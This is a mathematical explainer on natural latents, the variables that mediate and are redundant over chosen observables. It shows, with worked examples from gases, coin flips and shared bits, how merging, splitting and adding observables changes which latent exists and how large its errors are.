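# How natural latents depend on the choice and grouping of observables

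## What a natural latent is and where the observables enter

A natural latent is a variable that can be determined from any one of several pieces of data and that accounts for all the statistical dependence between them. Temperature is the standard example. Suppose a sealed container of gas is at equilibrium, and consider two small regions some distance apart, each still holding a vast number of molecules. Measuring the molecules in either region would be enough to work out the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, studying the molecules in one region reveals almost nothing more about those in the other.

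The gas is the standard example in *Natural Latents*, by the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025). They wanted to know when two minds with different internal concepts, such as a human and an AI system, must still share a concept. Their answer starts from a list of observables, which all their definitions require.

### The two conditions

An observable is one of the random variables X1, ..., Xn whose joint distribution (the probability of every combination of their values) is given. In the gas, X1 is the full microscopic state of the first region and X2 that of the second. A latent Λ is an additional variable. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines it by a conditional distribution P[Λ | X], which can be any rule that assigns probabilities to the values of Λ for each combination of values of the observables. A latent can therefore be an average, a label, a constant,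 or a copy of one of the observables, and need not be a hidden cause.

What narrows the field is a pair of conditions. The first is mediation: the observables are independent of one another given Λ, or

P[X1, ..., Xn | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] × ... × P[Xn | Λ].

A latent that meets this condition is a mediator. The second condition, redundancy, is that each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn) for some functions f1, ..., fn. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a redund. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund.

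Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is a redund over any observables, and X1 mediates between X1 and X2, since once X1 is fixed, X2 provides no further information about it. Meeting both conditions is difficult because a latent that contains more information is more likely to mediate but less likely to be redundant.

Redundancy as just stated is the strong form. Weak redundancy only requires that Λ be recoverable when any one observable is missing, so that each set of n − 1 observables determines it. With two observables the forms are equivalent, because leaving one out leaves the other. With three they can differ greatly. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let X3 be 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Any two of these bits determine the third, so the whole triple is a weak redund. It also trivially mediates, so it is a natural latent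 in the weak sense, containing two bits of information. There is no natural latent in the strong sense. A strong redund would have to be a function of X1 and also of X2, which are independent, so it could only be a constant. A constant doesn't mediate here, because the three bits are not independent of one another. "Natural latent" without qualification means the strong kind.

### Measuring the misses in bits

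Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so each comes with an error, measured in bits. The entropy H(Y) of a variable Y is the average number of bits it takes to specify Y's value, and H(Y | X) is the average number it still takes once X is known. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the average number of bits that knowing X saves in specifying Y. It is symmetric in X and Y.

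The mediation error measures how far the actual joint distribution is from the one that would hold if the observables were independent given Λ, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two observables, it equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information they still carry about each other once Λ is known.

For redundancy two different errors are in circulation. The deterministic one is H(Λ | Xi), which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* glosses as the number of bits needed on average to specify the latent for someone who has the observable. The stochastic one is I(Λ; the other observables | Xi), the amount that the rest of the data would add about Λ to what Xi already gives. A short identity links them:

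H(Λ | Xi) = I(Λ; the other observables | Xi) + H(Λ | all the observables).

The deterministic error therefore also includes any uncertainty about Λ that remains given all the data. Adding an unrelated fair coin toss to a natural latent leaves the stochastic error unchanged but raises the deterministic error by exactly one bit.

A reader's comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives a more everyday example. Suppose the temperature of a room affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether the person in front of it has goose bumps, and both change at about the same temperature. Someone who has looked at the mirror then learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, so temperature has a small stochastic error. Its deterministic error is large, because neither sign comes close to determining the exact temperature. Replacing temperature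 with a variable that records only whether it is above or below the changeover point fixes this.

For some time, it was an open question whether such a repair always exists. Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. A year later Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, gave a new proof, which has been verified with the proof-checking program Lean. It shows that for any two finite observables, if some latent has stochastic errors that sum to ε, then some function of the observables has deterministic errors that sum to at most 1771 × ε. Contributors to the discussion lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to any number of observables and to weak redundancy as well as strong. The bound is still loose in practice. With a constant of 96, a stochastic total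 of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the deterministic total is at most 0.96 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is near 2. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper uses the deterministic error throughout, which is what "redundancy error" usually means.

### Any mediator determines any redund

The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator over some observables and Λ′ is a redund over the same observables, then Λ′ is a function of Λ, even if the two latents were defined without reference to each other.

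With two observables, Λ accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. The information in Λ′ is present in both, so it must also be in Λ. More exactly, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of Λ, and so are f1(X1) and f2(X2). But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, since both are Λ′. Two independent variables can always be equal only if both are constant, so for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Λ′.

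The same reasoning survives approximation, and two inequalities are enough to show it. Whatever uncertainty about Λ′ remains after Λ splits into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would not, and the second part is at most H(Λ′ | X1). Hence

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ′ | X1) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ).

Next, X1 cannot carry more information about Λ′ than it carries about X2 and Λ′ together. That larger quantity is the mediation error plus whatever Λ′ adds for someone who already has X2, and the addition is at most H(Λ′ | X2). Hence

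I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X2).

Combining the two shows that H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound by a diagrammatic proof. If there are more than two observables and the redundancy is strong, the argument works with any two of them.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so this theorem applies to it in both roles. It is a function of every mediator, which makes it the smallest mediator, and every redund is a function of it, which makes it the largest redund. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural over the same observables, each is a function of the other. Natural latents are therefore unique up to isomorphism: Λ and Λ′ are the same variable with different labels, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, each has low entropy given the other. Wentworth and Lorell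 use this result to guarantee that one agent can translate its latents into another's.

The definition and the theorem both require at least two observables. With only one, mediation holds trivially, because a single variable has nothing to be independent of, and redundancy requires only that Λ be a function of X1. Every function of X1 is then a natural latent, from a constant up to X1 itself. The theorem fails because a constant mediates and X1 is a redund, but the constant does not determine X1. The data must therefore be divided into parts for the definition to pick out a particular latent.

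### When an exact natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent. According to Wentworth and Lorell, two observables have an exact natural latent precisely when they satisfy a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and are independent given the shared value. The latent is that value. Redundancy requires the constraint, which means that some feature of the first observable always agrees with some feature of the second. Mediation requires the independence.

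*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a garden with two species, where a red flower must be a tulip and a plant over 1.5 metres must be a sunflower. Either colour or height alone is enough to identify the species. If height and colour vary independently within each species, species is the natural latent over height and colour.

A case in numbers shows the structure better. Let S, A and B be independent fair bits, and let the observables be X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B), so that each contains the common bit S followed by a private bit. The joint probabilities are:

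| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 00** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 01** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 10** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 11** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The table has two blocks, with zeros everywhere else. Either observable alone determines which block the pair is in, and the two observables are independent within each block. The block label, S, is the natural latent and has one bit of entropy.

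A redund can vary only if some combinations of observable values have probability zero. Suppose a redund takes two different values, a and b. Some value x1 of the first observable goes with a, and some value x2 of the second goes with b. If x1 and x2 could occur together, the redund would have to equal both a and b, so that combination must have probability zero. When every combination is possible, the only redunds are therefore constants, and a constant mediates only if the observables are independent. In that case it is the trivial latent, which meets the formal definition of a natural latent but carries no information. For the gas, the states with near-zero probability are those in which one region looks like 10°C and the other like 20°C.

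We can check mechanically whether a finite table has an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* describes the first step, which is to draw a line between a value of X1 and a value of X2 whenever the two can occur together. A redund cannot change along a line, so the largest redund is the label of the connected cluster that the pair belongs to. The second step is to check whether the observables are independent inside every cluster. If they are, the label is the natural latent; otherwise, no exact one exists.

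Gács and Körner introduced the entropy of that label in 1973. It is never more than the mutual information, which is never more than the smallest number of bits that an exact mediator can carry about the observables (Wyner, 1975). An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal, and usually they are not. For a fair bit and a copy of it that is flipped one time in ten, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits.

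This makes exact natural latents very fragile. *Two Classical Answers* considers an example in which a fresh random bit replaces the shared bit in one observable one per cent of the time. Every combination of values is then possible, which eliminates the only nontrivial redund, even though the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. The approximate theory is much more robust to the same change. If the latent is the copy of the shared bit in X1, it still mediates exactly, X1 still determines it, and its entropy given X2 is about 0.045 bits. The size of the errors therefore matters much more than whether an exact natural latent exists.

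They do not always become negligible, though. If two observables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, no exact latent exists except a constant, which fails to mediate. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how close a latent can come. A latent that mediates exactly has a stochastic redundancy error of at least ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits on at least one side. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.46 bits, compared with 1.20 bits of mutual information between the observables. A latent that allows some mediation error can keep both kinds of error to 0.18 bits at the same correlation, and this figure rises only to about a fifth of a bit as the correlation approaches 1. The mutual information grows without limit over the same range, so the error becomes small relative to it but does not reach zero while any noise is left.

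### Natural over which observables?

In each formula so far, the data are already divided into observables X1, X2 and so on. Wentworth and Lorell say openly that their two agents must make the same predictions about the data and also agree on "some way to break up X" into individual observables. (A participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents* noted that the theorems do not always hold when the predictions agree only approximately.) Wentworth and Lorell typically picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this. The theorems hold for any division, but they do not supply one. "Natural" therefore means "natural over these observables", and uniqueness means one latent per list of observables.

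The table of bits shows that this matters. The data consists of four bits: two copies of S, plus A and B. If we put both copies of S into one observable and both private bits into the other, the distribution over the four bits stays the same, but the new observables are independent and their natural latent is a constant. This is because S is now wholly inside one observable instead of shared between the two.

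There are four ways to change the list of observables without changing the world. Grouping merges several variables into a single observable, and splitting reverses this. Coarsening replaces an observable with a function of it, such as replacing the positions and velocities of molecules with a pressure reading. Adding or dropping changes which variables are on the list. If we add a region from a second container, at an unrelated temperature, to the two regions of gas, temperature is no longer a redund over the three. Recoding replaces all the observables with new variables from which the old ones can be recovered exactly, such as replacing two measurements with their sum and difference.

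## Grouping observables together and splitting them apart

Merging observables or dropping one preserves a natural latent, as long as at least two observables remain. Splitting an observable or adding a new one can spoil it. These rules are easy to prove. Merging can still cause problems, because it can create a natural latent where none existed, and different ways of merging the same variables can create different ones.

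Take a latent Λ over a list of elementary variables X1, ..., Xn, and a grouping that divides the list into blocks.

### Merging and dropping

The mediation error compares the uncertainty of the blocks taken one at a time, given Λ, with their uncertainty taken together:

mediation error = (sum of H(block | Λ) over all blocks) − H(X1, ..., Xn | Λ).

With two blocks, this is the conditional mutual information from the previous section. Merging two blocks, U and V, leaves the last term unchanged and replaces H(U | Λ) + H(V | Λ) in the sum with H(U, V | Λ). The error falls by I(U; V | Λ), which is never negative. Any dependence between U and V now lies inside a single observable, so the mediation condition no longer requires Λ to account for it.

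Cluster analysis uses the same identity without the latent. In *MIC*, Kraskov (2008) calls it the grouping property. The mutual information among X, Y and Z equals the mutual information between X and Y plus the mutual information between Z and the pair (X, Y). Wentworth and Lorell have a more general rule that leads to the same inequality. If every distribution that fits one factorization exactly also fits another, then the error of the second is never larger than the error of the first. The rule covers merging because variables that are mutually independent given Λ remain independent when some of them are grouped into a block.

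Λ is at least as predictable from U and V together as from either alone, so H(Λ | U, V) is no larger than H(Λ | U) or H(Λ | V). The merged block's strong redundancy error is therefore at most the smaller of the errors for U and V. The same is true of the stochastic error, which differs from the deterministic one only by H(Λ | all the variables), a term that regrouping does not change.

Dropping an observable X removes one redundancy condition and leaves the others unchanged. It also lowers the mediation error by I(X; the other observables | Λ), which is never negative.

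A latent that is natural over a whole list of observables is also natural over every pair from it, and each pair has only one natural latent. So if two pairs have different natural latents, the whole list has none. A commenter on *natural latents the concepts* points out that if a hundred books have a natural latent, any two of them share exactly what all of them share, so two books are enough to find it. A mixed collection of trees has no natural latent, because two firs share features that a fir and an acacia do not.

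### Splitting and adding

Splitting an observable into two pieces, U and V, reverses merging, so it raises the mediation error by I(U; V | Λ). It can also leave a piece with too little information to determine Λ.

We can illustrate each kind of damage with the bits from the previous section, where the observables were (S, A) and (S, B) and S was their natural latent. Suppose the first observable also contains extra material, which we then split off as a separate observable. The table shows how the outcome depends on that material, and D is another independent fair bit.

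| Material split off | Mediation error of S | Redundancy error of S |
|---|---|---|
| (S, D) | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 bit |
| A second copy of (S, A) | 1 bit | 0 |
| A second copy of A | 1 bit | 1 bit |

S is an exact natural latent in all four cases before the split, but only in the top row afterward. D contains no information about S, so redundancy fails. A second copy of (S, A) determines S, but it also shares A with the observable it came from, so the two are not independent given S. With a second copy of A alone, both redundancy and independence fail.

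The same table also applies to adding an observable, because starting with (S, A) and (S, B) and adding the material in the left column as a third observable gives the same three observables and the same errors.

Adding an observable also makes it harder for any natural latent to exist, not just the one we began with. Liu, Xu and Chen (2010) proved in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* that the amount of information an exact mediator needs never falls when a variable is added. They contrast this with the entropy of the largest redund, which never rises. A natural latent must be both the smallest mediator and the largest redund, and each new observable can widen the gap between the two.

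The fair bit and its noisy copy from the previous section illustrate this. They need a mediator with 0.873 bits of information about them. We can treat both as noisy copies of one hidden fair bit and add a third copy, so that each pair still disagrees one time in ten. The formula in the same paper then gives 0.953 bits, and this approaches 1 bit as we add more copies. The largest redund is a constant however many copies there are.

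### Weak redundancy behaves differently

Weak redundancy requires that Λ be recoverable from the remaining observables when any one is left out. Merging observables means more is left out at once, so less remains to recover Λ from, and splitting them has the opposite effect.

Merging or dropping observables can break weak redundancy. Consider again the two coin tosses and the bit that compares them, whose natural latent in the weak sense is the whole triple. If we merge the two tosses, only the comparison bit remains when that block is missing, and it supplies just one of the two bits. If we drop the comparison bit instead, one toss would have to determine the other, and it can't. Each change raises the weak redundancy error from zero to one bit.

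The table below shows the effect on a fixed latent when at least two observables remain. Here, the redundancy error is the largest error over the conditions.

| Change | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two observables | Never rises | Never rises | Can rise from zero |
| Drop an observable | Never rises | Never rises | Can rise from zero |
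| Split an observable | Never falls, can rise | Never falls, can rise | Never rises |
| Add an observable | Never falls, can rise | Never falls, can rise | Never rises |

Redundancy can also be intermediate between weak and strong, requiring that Λ can still be determined after any two observables are removed, or any three, and so on. A contributor to the discussion of *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* extended Lorell's theorem to all these forms. Merging observables can turn an intermediate form into the strong one. If any k observables are enough to determine Λ, then Λ is a strong redund over every grouping whose blocks each contain at least k observables. This holds approximately for blocks of coin flips that are each long enough to reveal the coin's bias.

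### Three bits shared in pairs

Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let the observables be

X1 = (A, B), X2 = (B, C), X3 = (C, A).

Each pair of observables shares one bit, and no bit is in all three. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) describes a setting that would produce this pattern. An experimenter places three probes in a cluster of neurons, and each probe touches two neurons. These six neurons form three synchronized pairs, and no probe touches both members of a pair. A, B and C then record which pairs are firing.

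The three separate observables have no natural latent in the strong sense. A redund would have to satisfy f1(A, B) = f2(B, C) = f3(C, A). It cannot depend on A because f2 doesn't, on B because f3 doesn't, or on C because f1 doesn't, so it must be constant. A constant has a mediation error of 6 − 3 = 3 bits, since the observables have two bits of entropy each but only three bits together.

In the weak sense, the natural latent is (A, B, C). Any two observables together contain all three bits, and the observables are independent given those bits because the bits determine them completely. No smaller latent would mediate, because X1 and X2 both contain B and can be independent given Λ only if Λ determines B. Likewise, Λ must determine A and C for the other two pairs to be independent.

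Merging X1 and X2 gives a block that contains A, B and C. X3 contains C and A, so the block and X3 each determine (A, C). Since (A, C) also determines X3, the block and X3 are independent given (A, C), which makes (A, C) an exact natural latent. Merging either of the other pairs produces an exact natural latent in the same way. Dropping one observable also produces a natural latent, which is the bit that the remaining two share.

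| Observables | Natural latent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| {X1}, {X2}, {X3}, strong redundancy | None | |
| {X1}, {X2}, {X3}, weak redundancy | (A, B, C) | 3 bits |
| {X1, X2}, {X3} | (A, C) | 2 bits |
| {X1}, {X2, X3} | (A, B) | 2 bits |
| {X2}, {X1, X3} | (B, C) | 2 bits |
| {X1}, {X2} | B | 1 bit |
| {X2}, {X3} | C | 1 bit |
| {X1}, {X3} | A | 1 bit |

The three two-bit latents over the full data all meet both conditions exactly, but none is a relabeling of another. Knowing (A, C) gives no information about B, so H((A, B) | (A, C)) = 1 bit, and the same is true for every other pair. If we test (A, C) over the grouping {X1}, {X2, X3}, it has a mediation error of one bit because both blocks contain B, and a redundancy error of one bit because X1 does not contain C. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, which compares latents over the same observables.

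The example still works when neither block contains everything in the other. Liu and colleagues use a version in which each observable also has private noise, so neither block determines the other. The shared bits and the natural latents stay the same.

#### How far the separate observables are from having one

Although the separate observables have no exact natural latent, an approximate one might still be close. Some obvious candidates have these errors:

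| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors for X1, X2, X3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| (A, C) | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| (A, B, C) | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Each bit that we put into the latent removes one bit of mediation error and adds one bit of redundancy error. No other latent does better. To see why, let Λ be any function of the three bits and let R be the sum of its redundancy errors. Writing each H(Xi | Λ) as H(Xi) + H(Λ | Xi) − H(Λ) turns the formula for the mediation error into

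mediation error = 3 + R − 2H(Λ).

The total error is therefore 3 + 2(R − H(Λ)), and it remains to show that R is at least H(Λ). Suppose we learn A, then B, then C. The information gained about Λ at each step adds up to

H(Λ) = I(Λ; A) + I(Λ; B | A) + I(Λ; C | A, B).

The last term equals H(Λ | X1). Because B and C are independent, also knowing C can only make B more informative about Λ, so the middle term is at most I(Λ; B | A, C), which equals H(Λ | X3). Likewise, I(Λ; A) is at most I(Λ; A | B, C), which equals H(Λ | X2). Adding the three gives H(Λ) ≤ R, so the total is never below 3 bits. Random noise in the latent only increases the total.

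James and Crutchfield compare this distribution with another that has the same entropies and mutual informations among the observables, conditional or not. In the second distribution, every observable contains a common bit S and one of three parity bits, any two of which determine the third. This distribution is much closer to having a natural latent. Each observable determines S, and S leaves a mediation error of only one bit, so the total error is one bit instead of three. A formula that uses only the entropies of the observables gives the same result for both distributions, so it can't distinguish them.

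Pairwise comparisons also miss it because, as *Higher-order Common Information* (2024) points out, they measure how much information the variables share but not whether every pair shares the same information. The smallest mutual information between any two observables, a simple baseline for redundancy, is one bit in both distributions, although only the second has a bit that is in all three observables.

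Merging two observables in the second distribution makes the remaining one the natural latent, so this distribution also has three two-bit latents that differ by one bit. All three contain S, whereas no information is common to all three of (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C).

If we also allow splitting, we get yet another natural latent for the original example. If we divide X1, X2 and X3 into their six separate bits and group these by letter, each block contains two copies of the same bit. The blocks are then independent, and the natural latent is a constant.

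### When groupings must agree

Different groupings can have the same natural latent. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent over the finest grouping, in which every elementary variable is its own observable. We can reach any coarser grouping by a series of mergers, and no merger raises either error. Λ is therefore natural over every coarser grouping with at least two blocks, and by uniqueness it is the only one. For example, if separate regions of gas all have the same temperature, the natural latent doesn't depend on which regions we group together.

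The same argument applies to any two groupings of the same variables. Their common refinement divides each block of one grouping along the boundaries of the other. If the common refinement has a natural latent, that latent is also a natural latent of both groupings. Two groupings can therefore have different natural latents only if their common refinement has none. The groupings {X1, X2}, {X3} and {X1}, {X2, X3} fit this rule because their common refinement, the three separate observables, has no natural latent in the strong sense.

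Different groupings of the same observables can have different natural latents. Suppose we observe two firs and two acacias. All four trees share a bit T, the firs also share a bit F, and the acacias also share a bit K. The three bits are independent, and each tree has private noise as well. If we treat the four trees as separate observables, there is no natural latent, because the firs share (T, F) while a fir and an acacia share only T. If we group the trees by species, the natural latent is T, because F and K are each confined to one block. If each block contains one fir and one acacia, the natural latent is (T, F, K).

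The commenter who raised the tree example suggested treating each species concept as a variable, so that "tree" would be the natural latent over "fir", "acacia", "elm" and so on. Grouping trees by species gives the same result in this example. For dogs, *natural latents the concepts* uses large random sets that are not sorted by breed. By the reasoning just given, this puts facts about particular breeds into the latent, if each set has enough dogs of each breed to reveal them. Sorting the sets by breed would leave only what the breeds have in common.

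#### Agreement does not guarantee a finer latent

The converse of the rule fails, because two groupings can have the same natural latent even though their common refinement has none. For example, let P and Q be independent fair bits, and let X1 = P, X2 = Q, X3 = Q and X4 = P.

| Grouping | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| {X1, X2}, {X3, X4} | (P, Q) |
| {X1, X3}, {X2, X4} | (P, Q) |
| {X1, X4}, {X2, X3} | Constant |
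| {X1}, {X2}, {X3}, {X4} | None |

Every block in the top two rows contains both P and Q, so the latents agree exactly. The common refinement of these groupings is the list of four separate bits. A redund over that list is constant, because P and Q are independent, and a constant does not explain why X1 always equals X4. The third row shows why it is risky in practice to predict what one grouping will give from agreement between two others.

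If Λ mediates over both groupings, it also mediates over their common refinement. Given Λ, the blocks of the first grouping are independent of one another. If we cut one of these blocks along the boundaries of the second grouping, the pieces lie in different blocks of the second grouping, so they are also independent given Λ. Redundancy can still fail over the refinement, when no single piece contains enough information to determine Λ.

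A stronger kind of agreement is sufficient, in which the n groupings that each set one variable against all the rest have the same natural latent Λ. Every variable then determines Λ by itself, which gives strong redundancy over the finest grouping. Every variable is also independent of all the others given Λ, so the variables are mutually independent given Λ. Checking these n groupings is therefore enough to find out whether every coarser grouping will agree. With three variables, they are the only two-block groupings, and in the three-bit example they give three different results.

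### Groupings that almost agree

With approximate latents, the result becomes a limit on how much groupings can disagree. Suppose the common refinement has a latent Λ with mediation error m and redundancy error r. Over either of the coarser groupings, its errors are no larger. Let Λ1 and Λ2 be exact natural latents over those groupings. The theorem that a mediator determines a redund then gives H(Λ1 | Λ) ≤ m and H(Λ | Λ2) ≤ m′ + 2r, where m′ is the mediation error of Λ2. Since Λ2 is exact, m′ is zero, and so

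H(Λ1 | Λ2) ≤ m + 2r.

If Λ1 and Λ2 are only approximate and every error is at most ε, the bound becomes 6ε. With an error of 0.01 bits on each condition, the two latents can differ by up to 0.06 bits.

The bound also limits how small the errors can be for the finer observables. If two groupings have exact natural latents that leave d bits of each other undetermined, then every latent over their common refinement has m + 2r of at least d, so m or r is at least d/3. In the three-bit example, d is 1, but the smallest value of m + 2r is 2, which the latent (A, B, C) attains.

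There is also a way to detect trouble without finding any latents. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent over any two observables. The identity can be written as

total stochastic redundancy error − mediation error = I(Λ; all the data) − I(one observable; the other).

For a given latent, I(Λ; all the data) is the same however we divide the data into two blocks. If the mutual information between the blocks is d bits higher in one grouping than in another, any latent's errors over the two groupings must add up to at least d bits, so no latent can be exactly natural over both. In the example with P and Q, the mutual information is 2 bits for each of the groupings that agree and 0 for the one that doesn't. But groupings can have equal mutual information without agreeing, as in the three-bit example, where all three two-block groupings have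 2 bits of mutual information between their blocks.

Natural latents can differ in important ways even when the bound in bits is small. Suppose that A, B and C are each 1 with probability 0.001 instead of 1/2, so that each has an entropy of about 0.011 bits. Over the three separate observables, a constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of only 0.034 bits, so by this measure it is a very good approximate natural latent. The exact natural latents over the merged groupings are still (A, C), (A, B) and (B, C). If B records a rare but serious fault, one grouping has a natural latent that always reveals the fault and another has one that never does, even though the two latents differ by just 0.011 bits.

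## How the number and size of the groups set the error

Merging observables never raises a fixed latent's mediation error or strong redundancy error, but how far the errors fall depends on the size of the blocks. Repeated flips of one coin make a good test, because the flips are all alike and only their number matters. Suppose the coin's probability of heads, called its bias, is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly over any grouping, and the only error left is in redundancy.

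### Three flips, or two blocks of 500

Three single flips have no natural latent. The bias doesn't qualify because one flip, or even two, gives little information about it. No other variable qualifies either, because a strong redund must be recoverable from the first flip. That flip is a single bit, so apart from small errors the redund can only be the flip itself or a constant. The first flip has a redundancy error of 0.92 bits because the other flips predict it poorly. A constant has no redundancy error but explains none of the dependence among the flips, which is only 0.21 bits in total. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same conclusion for two flips, which are too few to identify the bias.

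To fix this, we can group 1,000 flips into two observables, the first 500 and the last 500. Each block gives a good estimate of the bias, and the blocks are independent given the bias. For these reasons, Wentworth and Lorell take the bias of a die to be a natural latent over two blocks of 500 rolls. The bias is already close to a weak redund over the single rolls, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls this kind of grouping the usual trick for turning weak redundancy into strong redundancy.

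*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same claim for two runs of 1,000 rolls, but adds the important qualifier that each run gives the bias "to reasonable precision".

### The median of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculated one case, in which someone flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the median is the majority result (they count a tie as heads). The two medians almost always agree unless the bias is very close to ½.

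Wentworth and Lorell treat the first run's median as the redund. The first run determines the median exactly, and the second run alone leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. An estimate of the bias from 1,000 flips is accurate to about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of ½. About 6% of possible biases fall in that range, and each leaves up to one bit of uncertainty.

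The bias is the mediator in this example, and its mediation error is zero. The theorem from the opening section therefore limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. We can halve this bound by keeping the two redundancy errors separate, because the first run's error is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The bias very nearly determines the median, but that doesn't make either of them a natural latent. Two runs of 1,000 flips have 3.88 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of these, which leaves a mediation error of 2.94 bits. The bias doesn't have this mediation error, but its redundancy error still needs checking.

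### What a second run adds

The stochastic redundancy error of the bias is what the second run adds to the first. After a large number n of flips, the remaining uncertainty about the bias follows roughly a bell curve, with variance b(1 − b)/n if the true bias is b. A bell curve with variance v has an entropy of ½ log2(2πev) bits. A second run of the same length doubles the data, which halves the variance, so the entropy falls by

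½ log2 2 = ½ bit.

The length of the runs cancels out. With longer runs, each estimate is more precise, but the second run still adds half a bit. The exact calculation for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 gives these figures:

| Flips in each of two blocks | Stochastic redundancy error of the bias | Mutual information between the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
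| 10 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 3.88 |

With more data, the error rises and levels off at half a bit. The standard claim that it falls to zero is true only relative to the mutual information, which keeps growing. *Two Classical Answers* gives the same half-bit limit for an exact mediator between two Gaussian observables that are almost perfectly correlated.

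For the temperature of a gas, a second region of equal size also halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the temperature. But if each region holds 10^20 molecules and the temperature could be anywhere in a range of a hundred degrees, the regions share roughly thirty bits, so half a bit is small in comparison.

The half bit of stochastic error applies to each unknown quantity. A six-sided die has five, because the probabilities of five faces fix the sixth, so its exact bias has a stochastic error of about 2.5 bits. The deterministic error is infinite for both the coin and the die, because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to specify and no finite run supplies them. *$500 Bounty Problem* similarly notes that two runs of 500 die rolls leave the low-order bits of the bias highly uncertain.

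The result changes if the bias can take only a few values. A contributor to the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* imagines picking one of 32 coins, with biases in equal steps from 0 to 1, and flipping it in two runs of 200. Neighbouring biases differ by 0.032. For a nearly fair coin, the share of heads in 200 flips typically differs from the bias by 0.035, so one run often can't distinguish a coin from its neighbours. With a million flips per run, the typical difference is only 0.0005, so either run would identify the coin almost perfectly and both kinds of redundancy error would be close to zero.

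### More blocks and unequal blocks

The same reasoning covers any division of a long run. If a block contains a fraction f of all the flips, adding the rest multiplies the variance by f, so the block's stochastic redundancy error is

½ log2(1/f).

With k equal blocks, f is 1/k for strong redundancy, so the error is ½ log2 k. For weak redundancy, with one block left out, f is (k − 1)/k and the error is ½ log2(k/(k − 1)). Both formulas assume large blocks.

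| Equal blocks | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 0.007 |

If we divide 1,000 flips into blocks of 100 and 900, the smaller block has an error of 1.66 bits and the larger one 0.076 bits. With ten equal blocks, the errors are the same for one block and for the other nine combined, because they also hold a tenth and nine tenths of the data. Redundancy depends on the larger of the two errors, so the best way to make two blocks is to split the flips evenly.

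*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* takes 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread, and reports a strong error of 2.139 bits and a weak error of 0.030. The formulas give nearly the same values, 2.29 and 0.031. They differ because the formulas leave out what we know before measuring, which is worth a quarter of a measurement here. If we include it, the strong error is ½ log2(24.25/1.25), or 2.139 bits. Grouping the measurements into two blocks of 12 would reduce the strong error to 0.49 bits.

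Grouping can help even though the weak errors in the table are small, because the theorems for weak redundancy add up an error for every observable. Wentworth and Lorell call the resulting bound "somewhat unimpressive" because it grows with the size of the system.

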